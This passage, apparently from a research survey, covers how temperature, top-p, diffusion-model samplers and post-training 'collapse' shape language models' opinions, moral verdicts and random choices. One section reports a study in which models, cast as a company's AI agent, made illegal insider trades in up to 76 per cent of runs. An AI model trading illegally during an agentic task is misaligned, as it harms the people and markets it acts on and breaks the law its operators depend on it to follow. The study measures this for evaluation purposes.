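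The setting has much of its effect early, at the choice between liberty and duty. By the end of the reasoning, the answer may be nearly settled. Bigelow and colleagues note that the last few tokens of an answer are often almost certain given the text before them. The probability of "Yes" measured after one finished line of reasoning therefore describes only that line of reasoning.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues estimated the whole sum for sixteen open-weight models on mathematics and science questions. They stopped the reasoning every 16 tokens and let the model finish 16 times from each stop. Higher temperatures kept more answers in contention and made the model settle on one later, but had a smaller effect on how often the leading answer changed.

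A model's reasoning can affect its decision even when there is no correct answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) asked the small model Qwen3-8B whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job. They chose eight prompts on which its decision varied from run to run, with an average of 46 per cent of answers in favour. For each prompt, they generated 500 reasoning texts and resampled from each sentence to see how the odds of a "yes" changed. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified strongly lowered those odds. Because the researchers chose the prompts for their variability, the 46 per cent does not show how evenly models usually split. For these applicants, however, an early sentence in the reasoning could help decide whether the model favoured an interview.

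*MoReBench* (2025) intervened more directly, replacing three open-weight models' own reasoning about moral dilemmas with human experts' arguments for one action or the other. It found that the content of the reasoning could change which action the model chose. But *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that turning reasoning on changed the ethical framework a model named more often than its verdict. A setting that selects among branches has little effect on stances when most of those branches end in the same stance.

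### Short answers and long ones

Much research on models' values uses one-word or one-letter answers because they are easy to count. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) checked whether the results hold for longer answers. They tested small models from five families, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, before and after post-training.

For the short form, the models chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. Each action came with a list of values that supported it, drawn from a set of 301. The researchers used TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games, to infer how strongly a model favoured each value, treating each dilemma as a match between two teams of values. For the long form, the same models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, with instructions to put the arguments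 they agreed with first. GPT-4o then identified the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier counted as more strongly preferred.

Preferences in short answers correlated only weakly with those in long answers, though post-training improved the match modestly. Part of the gap may come from the measurements, since choosing an action and ordering a list of arguments are different tasks. But that does not explain why, among the long answers, lists of 5 arguments agreed less with lists of 10 or 20 than those two did with each other, since all three used the same measure. Preferences were also less consistent on 63 questions about public issues, such as crime and automation, than on the everyday dilemmas.

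Nair and Wang sampled ten long answers per question at a temperature of 0.9 and found that the order of values varied between samples, though less so after post-training. They didn't compare decoding settings, but their results are a reason for caution about calculating temperature's effect from option letters. If a model's preferences differ between a one-word reply and a page of argument, temperature's effect on the reply may not predict its effect on the page, even without considering that a stance's probability can be split across several wordings.

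### Models that fill in blanks

All the models discussed so far write from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over several steps, in varying order. Its sampler therefore has to choose which positions to fill first, as well as which token to put in each.

*Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) showed that the second decision can change which groups and opinions appear in the text. The study used two open diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, each with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the sampler draws a candidate token for every blank position, scores each position, and commits, or permanently writes, the tokens at the highest-scoring positions. The other positions stay blank and get new candidates at the next step.

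Under LLaDA's default rule, a position's score is the probability of the token the sampler drew. Che and colleagues call this peeking. Suppose a position has "he" at 60 per cent and "she" at 40. A drawn "he" scores 0.6 and a drawn "she" scores 0.4, so "she" is more likely to score below other positions and be turned back into a blank. If the sampler commits the position 60 per cent of the time after drawing "he" and 30 per cent of the time after drawing "she", then in any one step it writes "he" with probability 0.36 and "she" with probability 0.12. These odds of 3 to 1 give "she" a final probability of 25 per cent instead of 40.

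Che and colleagues prove in general that, if the surrounding text stays fixed, peeking multiplies the odds of the more probable option over the less probable one by at least 1. They estimate the factor at about 2.3 for LLaDA, enough to lower an option's probability from 40 per cent to 22 per cent. For Dream, which offers a peeking rule as an optional setting, the estimate is about 50, with a wide margin of error. The factor is exactly 1 for a rule that scores each position by its most probable token, whichever token the sampler drew, and switching LLaDA to such a rule takes one line of code.

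To separate the sampler's effect from the model's, they ran the model once on a blank text and compared its own probabilities for female and male pronouns at the position where the first pronoun was most likely to appear. They checked the result against slow, faithful sampling at T = 1, with 120 stories for each of 60 occupations, and the two methods ranked the occupations almost identically.

LLaDA gave a female protagonist a probability of 66 per cent in a story about a manager, but only 21 per cent of the manager stories it generated with the default sampler had one.

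The order of writing must be part of the explanation for this reversal. Peeking favours whichever option is ahead, so on its own it would have favoured the woman. The temperature of 0.5 used for the stories should also have helped her, raising 66 per cent to about 79 by the odds rule. LLaDA's sampler fills in the positions it is most confident about first, and Che and colleagues found that this early text leaned male. When the sampler reached the pronoun, the surrounding words had often made "he" the more probable choice, and peeking then reinforced it.

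They tested this by taking half-written stories about occupations to which the model had given roughly even odds, and finishing them all in random order. Stories begun in order of confidence had male protagonists 69 per cent of the time, and those begun in random order 49 per cent. Operators can also make a diffusion model faster by committing several tokens per step, and going from one to four raised LLaDA's share of male protagonists on these occupations from 55 to 80 per cent.

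### The effect on opinions

Che and colleagues also asked both models 250 multiple-choice questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions, 20 times each. The table shows the results at T = 1 without truncation. Entropy measures how spread out the answers are and is zero when all are the same. The "near-unanimous" columns count questions on which one option received at least 90 per cent of the answers although the model had given no option more than 70 per cent.

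| Sampler | LLaDA, entropy kept | LLaDA, near-unanimous | Dream, entropy kept | Dream, near-unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peeking | 42% | 13.6% | 45% | 16.0% |
| Without peeking | 78% | 2.8% | 87% | 2.0% |
| Fork-First Sampling (their fix) | 93% | 0.8% | 91% | 0.4% |

Exact sampling would keep only about 91 per cent, because 20 answers rarely reproduce a distribution perfectly. Peeking therefore removed more than half the spread at the setting that leaves an ordinary model's probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5 with top-p at 0.9, the near-unanimous share rose to 37 per cent for LLaDA with peeking but was already 29 per cent without it, so the low temperature caused most of the narrowing and the commit rule added to it. The study didn't control for the order of the options, which can itself affect a model's survey answers.

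Raising the temperature barely corrects the exaggeration when the sampler peeks. Che and colleagues summarised each sampler by a slope that equals 1 when the stories follow the model's own probabilities and exceeds 1 when they exaggerate them. As the temperature rose from T = 0.3 to T = 1.3, LLaDA's slope fell from 1.81 to 0.57 without peeking, but only from 2.00 to 1.43 with it. A higher temperature makes the sampler draw more minority tokens, but the commit rule keeps rejecting them. Switching off peeking and raising the temperature brings the slope to 1 somewhere between T = 0.7 and T = 1, but badly degrades the text. At T = 1, 87 per cent of the stories meant to be in English contained Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

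*A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) proposes a second temperature that adds randomness to the choice of position. It proves, under certain assumptions, that raising this temperature increases variety at tokens where a text could go either way. When Che and colleagues tried that sampler, the slope for LLaDA was 1.88, no better than the default's 1.80, while the slope for Dream fell from 2.97 to 2.54. The method still scores positions by the drawn token, and more variety does not guarantee that the outputs match the model's own proportions.

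Their own fix, Fork-First Sampling, settles the sensitive choice before the model writes anything else. It reads the model's probabilities for "she" and "he" from the blank text, draws one at random according to those probabilities, writes it where the protagonist's first pronoun is likely to go, and lets the usual sampler fill in the rest. This brought the slope to 1.04 for LLaDA and 1.05 for Dream, and at least 98 per cent of stories kept the chosen gender. Each story takes about 2 per cent more computation. For the opinion questions, the method draws the answer letter in the same way.

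The operator can also replace the model's probabilities with a target, such as equal numbers of women and men. Che and colleagues call that target a normative choice and recommend that anyone who deploys the method disclose it. But the method works only when the outcome depends on one token known in advance, such as a pronoun or an option letter. It cannot control a stance that emerges over three paragraphs, so it does not help with the open-ended political answers for which split wordings matter most.

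For comparison, they ran the same story prompts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary left-to-right model. Its share of female protagonists was 78.6 per cent at T = 1, 80.5 per cent at T = 0.5 with top-p at 0.9, and 81.7 per cent under greedy decoding. This change of about three points is small next to LLaDA's. But the figures pool 60 occupations, and a prompt that produces women in 70 per cent of stories when sampled would produce them in all or none under greedy decoding. As with the averages of simulated surveys, shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out, or the model may have had little variety to lose.

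## How training limits what the settings can change

Decoding settings can only reshape the probabilities a model produces. Assistant models often put nearly all the probability on one answer, so sampling at T = 1 returns the same stance on nearly every call. Researchers call this collapse, and much of it comes from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

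### The same answer on every call

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this with prompts that specified how often each answer should appear. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for one draw at a time, 200 times per prompt, at T = 1 with no truncation. One prompt specified A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and GPT-4o answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B all 200 times. The percentages affected only which option the model always gave. Another prompt specified 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o avoided the forbidden numbers but always answered 1.

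Requests for a random number produced similar results. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 per cent of calls when asked for a number between 1 and 100, and 7 in 97 per cent when asked for one between 1 and 10. When the prompt ruled out 42, the most common choice was 37, at 52 per cent.

Jang and colleagues scored these failures by total variation distance, which compares the share of each answer in two distributions:

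total variation distance = ½ × the sum, over all answers, of the absolute difference between the two shares

The total variation distance between two distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. For a 70/30 target and a 100/0 result, it is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30 per cent of the answers would have to change to match the target.

They then tested opinions with Pew Research Center poll questions from OpinionQA, the collection introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Each prompt described an American by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and asked for that person's answer on a five-point scale. To measure repetition, they paired 20 questions with five personas each and ran every pair 50 times. In 57 of the 100 pairs, all 50 answers were the same. In 80 pairs, one answer appeared in more than 90 per cent of runs.

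A persona that gives consistent answers is not necessarily at fault, since a real person would probably repeat themselves too. But many people share the same six attributes and still disagree. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) compared this kind of disagreement with the variation between repeated runs of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of a real participant in the European Social Survey. The profiles accounted for only 19 per cent of the variance in the real participants' answers. Repeated runs with the same profile added variation equal to just 12 per cent of the variance the profiles left unexplained.

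Users may not notice collapse, because the wording can vary while the content stays the same. *Ask Again* (2026) collected about 20,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity by repeating the same queries. Fewer than one in a thousand pairs of answers to the same query had identical text. Yet on a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical lists, the ranked lists in ChatGPT's answers averaged about 0.95, and Gemini's about 0.69. The study compared lists rather than stances, but it shows why varied wording is poor evidence of varied content.

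### Why raising the temperature is not enough

The odds rule shows how far a collapsed model is from a 70/30 split. If the score of A exceeds the score of B by g, the odds of A at temperature T are exp(g ÷ T). A 70/30 split means odds of 7 to 3, so with a gap of 14 the required temperature is:

T = g ÷ ln(7/3) = 14 ÷ 0.847 ≈ 16.5

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 on the 70/30 prompt, so producing a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17.4, which they describe as near 17. OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2. With a gap of 14, that maximum still leaves odds of exp(7), or about 1,100 to 1. The gap was only 6.5 when the prompt left out the 70/30 instruction, so asking for variety made the output less varied.

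Removing the limit on temperature would not help much in an ordinary chatbot, because raising the temperature evens out the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose 100,000 nonsense tokens each score 40 below A. At T = 1 their combined probability is negligible, but at T = 16.5 it is almost 9,000 times that of A. An operator could first restrict the choice to A and B, but would still need a different temperature for each question because the gap in scores varies. It was 3.75 on a prompt asking for a 50/30/20 split, and more than 16 on one with five options.

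Temperature also cannot correct a model that favours the wrong answer. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) described a coin that should land heads 0.5 per cent of the time, but the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 67.8 per cent. Raising the temperature would move that towards 50 per cent but no lower. Even when they used the correct distribution to choose the best temperature for each of 100 such targets, the typical error fell by only 19 per cent.

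Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, varied all three common settings while asking Qwen3 models for random digits and for draws from a bell curve. Temperature ranged from 0 to 2, top-p from 0.1 to 1, and top-k from 10 to no limit. They changed one setting at a time and kept the others at the recommended T = 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. The answers failed statistical tests for the requested distribution every time. They also failed at temperatures from 2.5 to 10, where many became unreadable.

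The ablation by Gu and colleagues shows that these settings can't repair a model's random choices, but it doesn't show that they have no effect. The tests measured whether the answers matched a target, not whether the settings changed them, and the researchers noted that high temperatures did bring the answers closer to the target.

Decoding settings had a small effect on accuracy on survey questions. When Jang and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0.7 to 1.5 on 13 of their questions, the average distance from the Pew results fell from 0.490 to 0.463. Varying top-p between 0.5 and 1 changed the distance by about 0.01.

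### Where collapse comes from

Base models are also bad at sampling from a stated distribution, but post-training usually makes them worse at it. Jang and colleagues compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their assistant versions on five stated distributions. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5. There were exceptions, such as a 70/30 split that Llama's assistant version reproduced with an error of 0.02, against 0.15 for its base model.

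In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, the instruction-tuned model also chose numbers less evenly than its base model in all 15 usable pairs. Gu and colleagues measured the probability that models gave each digit from 0 to 9 when asked for a random one. In the base versions of Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B, every digit had a probability between about 5 and 14 per cent. In the post-trained versions, the most likely digit had a probability of 66 and 69 per cent respectively.

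The developers of OLMo-2 released the model as it stood after each stage of training, so Jang and colleagues could follow the error as it grew:

| OLMo-2 after | What the stage trains on | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (base model) | General text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers to imitate | 0.321 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | 0.411 |
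| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Tasks whose answers a program can check | 0.442 |

Each stage starts from the one before, so the table can't show what any stage would do alone. But further training does not always cause collapse. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens without instructions, had an error of 0.168, slightly below the base model's 0.203.

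The comparison is imperfect because the base models received three worked examples in each prompt and the assistants received none. To address this, Jang and colleagues gave every version the same prompt and scaled the weight changes from fine-tuning up or down. For OLMo-2, the error rose from 0.236 with none of the change from supervised fine-tuning to 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125 per cent.

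Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the problem to the people who rate answers for preference training. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness and found that raters scored the more typical answer as more helpful, measuring typicality by its probability under a base model. Preference training rewards highly rated answers and penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Let α be the strength of the raters' preference for typical text and β the strength of the penalty. Among answers that are otherwise equally good, the mathematical optimum is:

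probability after training ∝ (probability in the base model)^γ, where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

This is the same power rule that temperature follows, with γ in place of 1/T. If γ were 5, preference training would turn a 60/40 split into 88/12, as a temperature of 0.2 would. The power applies to complete answers, as in power sampling, so stances that are usually worded the same way should gain the most probability. An operator who then sets T = 1 does not undo this sharpening.

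The formula covers only part of what happens on contested questions, where raters may also prefer one stance or a refusal to take one. Typicality in preference ratings also cannot be the whole cause of collapse. OLMo-2's error rose during supervised fine-tuning, before the preference stage, and Mistral's assistant collapsed although its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also found that diversity fell before preference training. On a scale where 100 per cent is maximum diversity, poems from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 45.4 per cent before post-training. With ordinary prompts, they scored 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after preference training.

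### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

GPT-4o could describe the distributions that it failed to sample from. Its average error was 0.03 when Jang and colleagues asked for a list of 20 draws or for the probabilities themselves, but 0.52 when they asked for one draw per call.

The same contrast appeared on the 100 poll questions. In the sampling method, GPT-4o answered each question once as each of 100 personas, and the pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the Pew results. In the describing method, GPT-4o estimated in a single call what share of the population would choose each answer, and the distance was 0.22. Drawing the personas from the people who had answered each question did not improve the sampling method, whose distance was then 0.48. Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, describing had a distance of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for sampling.

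The lists of 20 had almost the same order on every call, which suggests that the model wrote out a sequence with roughly the right proportions rather than choosing items at random. When the prompt asked for a list of one item, the collapse returned.

Step-by-step instructions failed for a similar reason. One prompt told GPT-4o to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and choose A if the number was below 0.7. Every number it wrote was between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always chose A.

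A model can describe public opinion accurately without taking stances in the same proportions. GPT-4o might correctly report that a population is split 60/40 on a policy and still defend the same side whenever someone asks for its view. Jang and colleagues add that without survey data for a population, nobody can check in advance whether the model's description of its opinions is accurate.

### Getting the spread back

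Verbalized sampling uses a model's ability to describe a distribution of answers. The prompt asks for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each, and ordinary software can then draw one at random. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised the diversity of poems, stories and jokes to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request. In the Llama example, it kept poem diversity at around 30 per cent after preference training. In tests on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, the benefit added to that of temperature. On Jang and colleagues' poll questions, verbalized sampling did about as well as their own describing prompt (0.23 against 0.22).

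It works less well with weak models. Arabi and colleagues found that it lowered the median error of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model only from 0.589 to 0.518, because the probabilities the model wrote were wrong.

Varying the prompt is another option, useful when a simulation needs a separate answer from each persona. Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona description. The distance from the Pew results fell by 21 per cent, from 0.46 to 0.36, with no extra calls to the model. Changing only spaces, punctuation and an opening phrase reduced the distance by about an eighth as much.

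Differences between Democratic and Republican personas also came closer to those in the polls, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68, so the added variety was not just noise. If reordering the options can change a model's answer, getting the same answer 50 times from one fixed prompt is weak evidence of a settled position.

Training can also restore the spread of answers. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compiled more than 90 tasks in which answers naturally vary, including surveys and random draws. They trained models on some of these tasks and tested them on the rest, which came from separate data sources. Each training example contained a task description followed by several outputs from the same source in random order. Because the model couldn't predict exactly which output came next, it did best by giving each possible output a probability that matched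 its true frequency.

The researchers then compared the models' answers with opinion distributions from GlobalOpinionQA, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.094 as a base model, 0.270 as a standard assistant and 0.077 after Spectrum Tuning. After the same tuning, Llama also improved on its base model, while Qwen roughly matched its own. Applying Spectrum Tuning to the assistant instead of the base model gave about the same average result across all the distribution tests, so collapse appears to be reversible. On separate tests of valid and varied output, the advantage of Spectrum Tuning persisted at temperatures from 0.5 to 10. However, the tuned models performed worse than standard assistants on general benchmarks.

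Arabi and colleagues used reinforcement learning. For each prompt, their method samples 64 answers and scores each one by comparing its target share with its share among the other 63:

score = 2 × (target share − share among the other answers)

If B should appear 30 per cent of the time and only 6 of the other 63 answers are B, an answer of B scores about +0.41. Answers that are too common score below zero. On prompts that stated a country's opinion distribution and asked for one draw from it, the best of four temperatures left an error of 0.25, and training reduced it to 0.04 or less. The trained model also improved when the prompt named only the country. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 2.1 points.

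In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models only on mathematical distributions and found that the improved calibration carried over to ordinary language. When asked for a random weekday, Qwen3-14B answered "Wednesday" about 80 per cent of the time before training and about 40 per cent afterwards. Scores on school mathematics problems fell. None of these studies tested prose arguments about contested questions, and Arabi and colleagues' method requires a finite list of possible answers.

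### Where the settings still matter

In assistant models, decoding settings don't matter for a fully collapsed question. With a gap of 14 between the top two scores, users would notice practically no difference between greedy decoding, T = 1 and T = 2.

Decoding settings still matter where the probability remains divided. In 20 of Jang and colleagues' 100 pairs of question and persona, no answer exceeded 90 per cent. In those pairs, a lower temperature would make the minority answers rarer, and greedy decoding would remove them. A temperature of 1.5 raised the average entropy of GPT-4o's repeated answers by nearly half, though from a very low level. The average effect on accuracy was small, but individual questions could still have been affected.

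Even 50 identical answers do not prove that the alternatives have negligible probability. An answer with a probability of 2 per cent has a 36 per cent chance of never appearing in 50 calls. At T = 2, the odds rule would raise that answer's probability to 12.5 per cent.

Collapse also varies between models. Jang and colleagues repeated their tests on five models besides GPT-4o, again at T = 1. The table shows the share of the commonest answer on three of them:

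| Model | Random number from 1 to 100 | Stated 70/30 split | Equal chance of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% (42) | 100% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% (53) | 83% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33% (1) | 99% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% (47) | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% (42) | 99% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% (73) | 77% | 46% |

GPT-5.4 was far less collapsed than GPT-4o and came close to the requested 70/30 split, so a sampler could change its output more. But not all newer models are more varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is not.

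Collapse can also be partial. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to pick one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose server C 70 per cent of the time and server B 30 per cent, and almost never chose the other two. If that choice depended on a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would change the 70/30 split to about 85/15, but no ordinary temperature would make the model choose the other two servers often.

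Outsiders cannot run such experiments on at least one newer model. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects temperature, top-p and top-k settings, so its tests of that model had to use the provider's default sampling. Researchers can still repeat a question to see whether the answers differ, but they can't test how a different setting would change the mix of answers.

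## What happened when researchers varied the settings

Researchers first varied decoding settings to study fairness. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness in Open-Ended Language Generation*, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) changed temperature, top-k and top-p and measured how the resulting texts portrayed different demographic groups. Settings that made the text more varied also made it more negative. In *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) compared the spread of opinion in GPT's labels for subjective material with the spread in human annotators' labels.

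In later experiments, researchers asked the same model moral or political questions at several temperatures. The reported effects range from almost nothing to 48 percentage points, partly because the experiments measured different things.

### Verdicts on everyday dilemmas

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each came with about 32 human verdicts on average. The researchers put each dilemma to a model as many times as there were human verdicts, and each time the model had to answer "acceptable" or "unacceptable" and give a reason. They did this at T = 0 and T = 1 and scored the results by the gap between the model and the public:

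gap = | share of people answering "acceptable" − share of the model's answers that were "acceptable" |

The average gap was smaller at T = 1 in all 13 comparisons, which covered ten models, two ways of giving a model a persona, and a panel that mixed the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap fell from 41 points to 29, for GPT-4o-mini from 34 to 25, and for Qwen 1.5 72B only from 34 to 31.

The gap measures how close a model's answers are to people's, so it can stay the same when the model's stance changes. If people are split 50/50 and a model goes from saying "acceptable" 80 per cent of the time to 20 per cent, its favoured verdict has reversed but the gap is still 30 points. The gap is also not always smaller at T = 1. If 95 per cent of people say "acceptable" and the model says so 75 per cent of the time at T = 1, greedy decoding would raise the model's figure to 100 per cent and shrink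 the gap from 20 points to 5.

The scores do set a minimum for how much the answers changed. A model's gap on a dilemma cannot change by more than its share of "acceptable" answers does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share must therefore have changed by at least 12 points on average across the dilemmas, and GPT-4o-mini's by at least 9, though the actual changes could be much larger.

Sampling at T = 1 still left the models far from the public on the most divisive dilemmas. The GPT models had an average gap of about 34 points on these and often gave a dilemma the same verdict nearly every time. Changing the prompt helped more. When Russo and colleagues gave the models a different set of human values for each answer, drawn from the values people had cited on similar topics, the gap fell to 8 points. Without those values, the smallest gap was the mixed panel's, which fell from 29 points at T = 0 to 22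 at T = 1.

### Who should get the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to choose between two patients who both needed the one available kidney. The patients in each of the 14 pairs differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. The researchers ran each model on every pair 60 times at T = 1 and 10 times each at T = 0 and T = 2.

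For most pairs, the preferred patient was the same at every temperature. In two pairs, temperature appeared to have a large effect. The patients in scenario 6 are identical except that one has an extra drink a day. GPT-4o chose the lighter drinker in all 60 runs at T = 1 and the heavier drinker in all 10 runs at both other temperatures. In scenario 9, where only the number of dependants differs, it switched from the patient with more dependants to the one with fewer. Five other models also reversed their choices in the same two scenarios.

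Temperature is a poor explanation for the reversals. It never changes the order of the scores, and an answer given in every run at T = 1 should not disappear at both lower and higher temperatures. A labelling error fits much better. The results for scenarios 6 and 9 may have been swapped in the T = 0 and T = 2 runs, and swapping them back removes the reversals in all six models. With that correction, Gemini 1.5 Pro would choose the patient with fewer dependants in 80, 77 and 60 per cent of runs as the temperature rises from 0 to 2, a gradual flattening of the kind the odds rule predicts. Dickerson and colleagues report the reversals but don't explain them.

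With that correction, Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model whose majority choice clearly changes. At T = 1 it favoured the patient with fewer dependants in four scenarios, by 65 to 98 per cent. At T = 0 it favoured that patient in exactly 3 of 10 runs in each of the four. Each run was one continuous conversation in which the model could see its earlier answers, so it probably settled early on one rule in three runs and on the other in seven. A small difference near the start could then determine several later answers.

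Most of the models' answers varied little even at T = 1, so lowering the temperature could not reduce the variation much. At T = 1, between 0.2 and 6.2 per cent of a model's answers went against its own majority choice, compared with 17.3 per cent for human respondents. Ten runs are also too few to detect a rare answer reliably.

In a separate test, the models could flip a coin instead of choosing. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 almost always did so at T = 2. This is weak evidence of either model's views, including any moral uncertainty, because much of their output at that temperature was gibberish and the researchers resampled until they got a clear decision.

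### Insider trading by an AI agent

The largest temperature effect comes from a test of what models do, which may differ from what they would say if asked their opinion. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, used an existing scenario in which a scripted history casts the model as a company's AI agent with an opportunity for illegal insider trading. The model's next message shows whether it makes the trade. They ran seven models 300 times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1, with top-p fixed at 1 so that it excluded no tokens.

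DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3 per cent of runs at T = 0 and 53.3 per cent at T = 0.6, but the rate declined at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7 per cent at T = 0 to about 30 per cent from T = 0.7 upwards. Mistral Small 3.2 broke the law in 59 to 76 per cent of runs at every temperature, slightly less often as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, had rates indistinguishable from zero at every temperature.

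Qwen's violation rate at low temperature was higher than the odds rule for a single token predicts. If the decision depended on one token with a 30 per cent chance of leading to the trade at T = 1, the violation rate at T = 0.3 would be about 6 per cent. More than half of Qwen's increase had happened by T = 0.3, so the actual rate there was 15 per cent or more. The agent writes a whole message, so temperature can affect many token choices before the trade, as it does when a model reasons before answering.

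When Libert and colleagues repeated the 300 runs six times at a fixed temperature, the violation rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points. If that means the gap between the highest and lowest of the six results, chance alone would produce about as much, roughly 7 points for a rate near one half. Surprisingly, the variation was no smaller at T = 0, where the same prompt should always give the same answer. DeepSeek's 48-point rise is far outside this range, but a 5-point difference between two temperatures could easily be noise.

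The wording of the scenario mattered more than temperature. At T = 0.7, Llama 3.3 70B never made the trade under some company names and made it in 88.7 per cent of runs under another. Rewording also changed DeepSeek's rate by up to 70.7 percentage points and Qwen's by up to 48.7. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS never made the trade in 27,000 reworded trials. They may be firmly disposed against insider trading, or training may have taught them to refuse this scenario, which had already been published. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, so the results are weak evidence of how temperature would affect these models on a less familiar dilemma.

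### Positions on the Political Compass

The Political Compass Test asks for agreement or disagreement with 62 propositions on a four-point scale. It scores the answers on two axes from −10 to +10, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the test to eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other details for each condition. They also asked the models to answer as people with specified political views.

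For each proposition, the researchers read the model's scores for the four permitted answers, without sampling an answer, and converted the scores into probabilities. They then multiplied the points that the test gives each answer by its probability, as Abels and colleagues did with survey answers, and added up the results.

The researchers could calculate the effect of any temperature from stored scores, without sampling noise, and did so from T = 0 to T = 2 for the four largest models. The smaller models stayed near the centre of the compass at every temperature, apparently because they hardly responded to the content of the propositions.

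As the temperature rose, the positions of the political personas moved closer together in all four models. This is because random answers in this design average out to the centre of the compass, just as they average out to the midpoint of a survey scale.

The second finding concerns stability. Debevc and colleagues split the variation in a model's position into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each prompt + variance between the prompts' average positions

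One part of the total is the model's uncertainty on a fixed prompt, and the other is how much its average answer shifts when the prompt changes. Lowering the temperature reduced the uncertainty on a fixed prompt but increased the shift between prompts, so the total stayed roughly the same.

For example, a hypothetical model agrees with a proposition 60 per cent of the time under one wording and 40 per cent under another. Agreement scores 1 and disagreement scores 0.

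| Setting | Agrees, wording 1 | Agrees, wording 2 | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| T = 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Someone who tested only the first wording with greedy decoding would get the same answer every time and might conclude that the model firmly agrees, while someone who tested only the second might conclude that it firmly disagrees. Debevc and colleagues conclude that greedy decoding hides uncertainty in the model's dependence on the prompt, and they recommend T = 1 for estimating political positions.

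Changing the temperature affected the Gemma models' results fairly little, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence acquired in post-training, but it affected the Qwen models' results much more. The same setting can therefore distort one model's measured politics more than another's.

In a separate check, Debevc and colleagues looked at which of the four answers was most probable, which temperature cannot change. Without a persona, the largest Gemma model's most probable answer pointed in the libertarian-left direction on about 70 per cent of the propositions on each axis. Temperature changes only how strongly the average position reflects this lean.

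### Simulated voters in Chile

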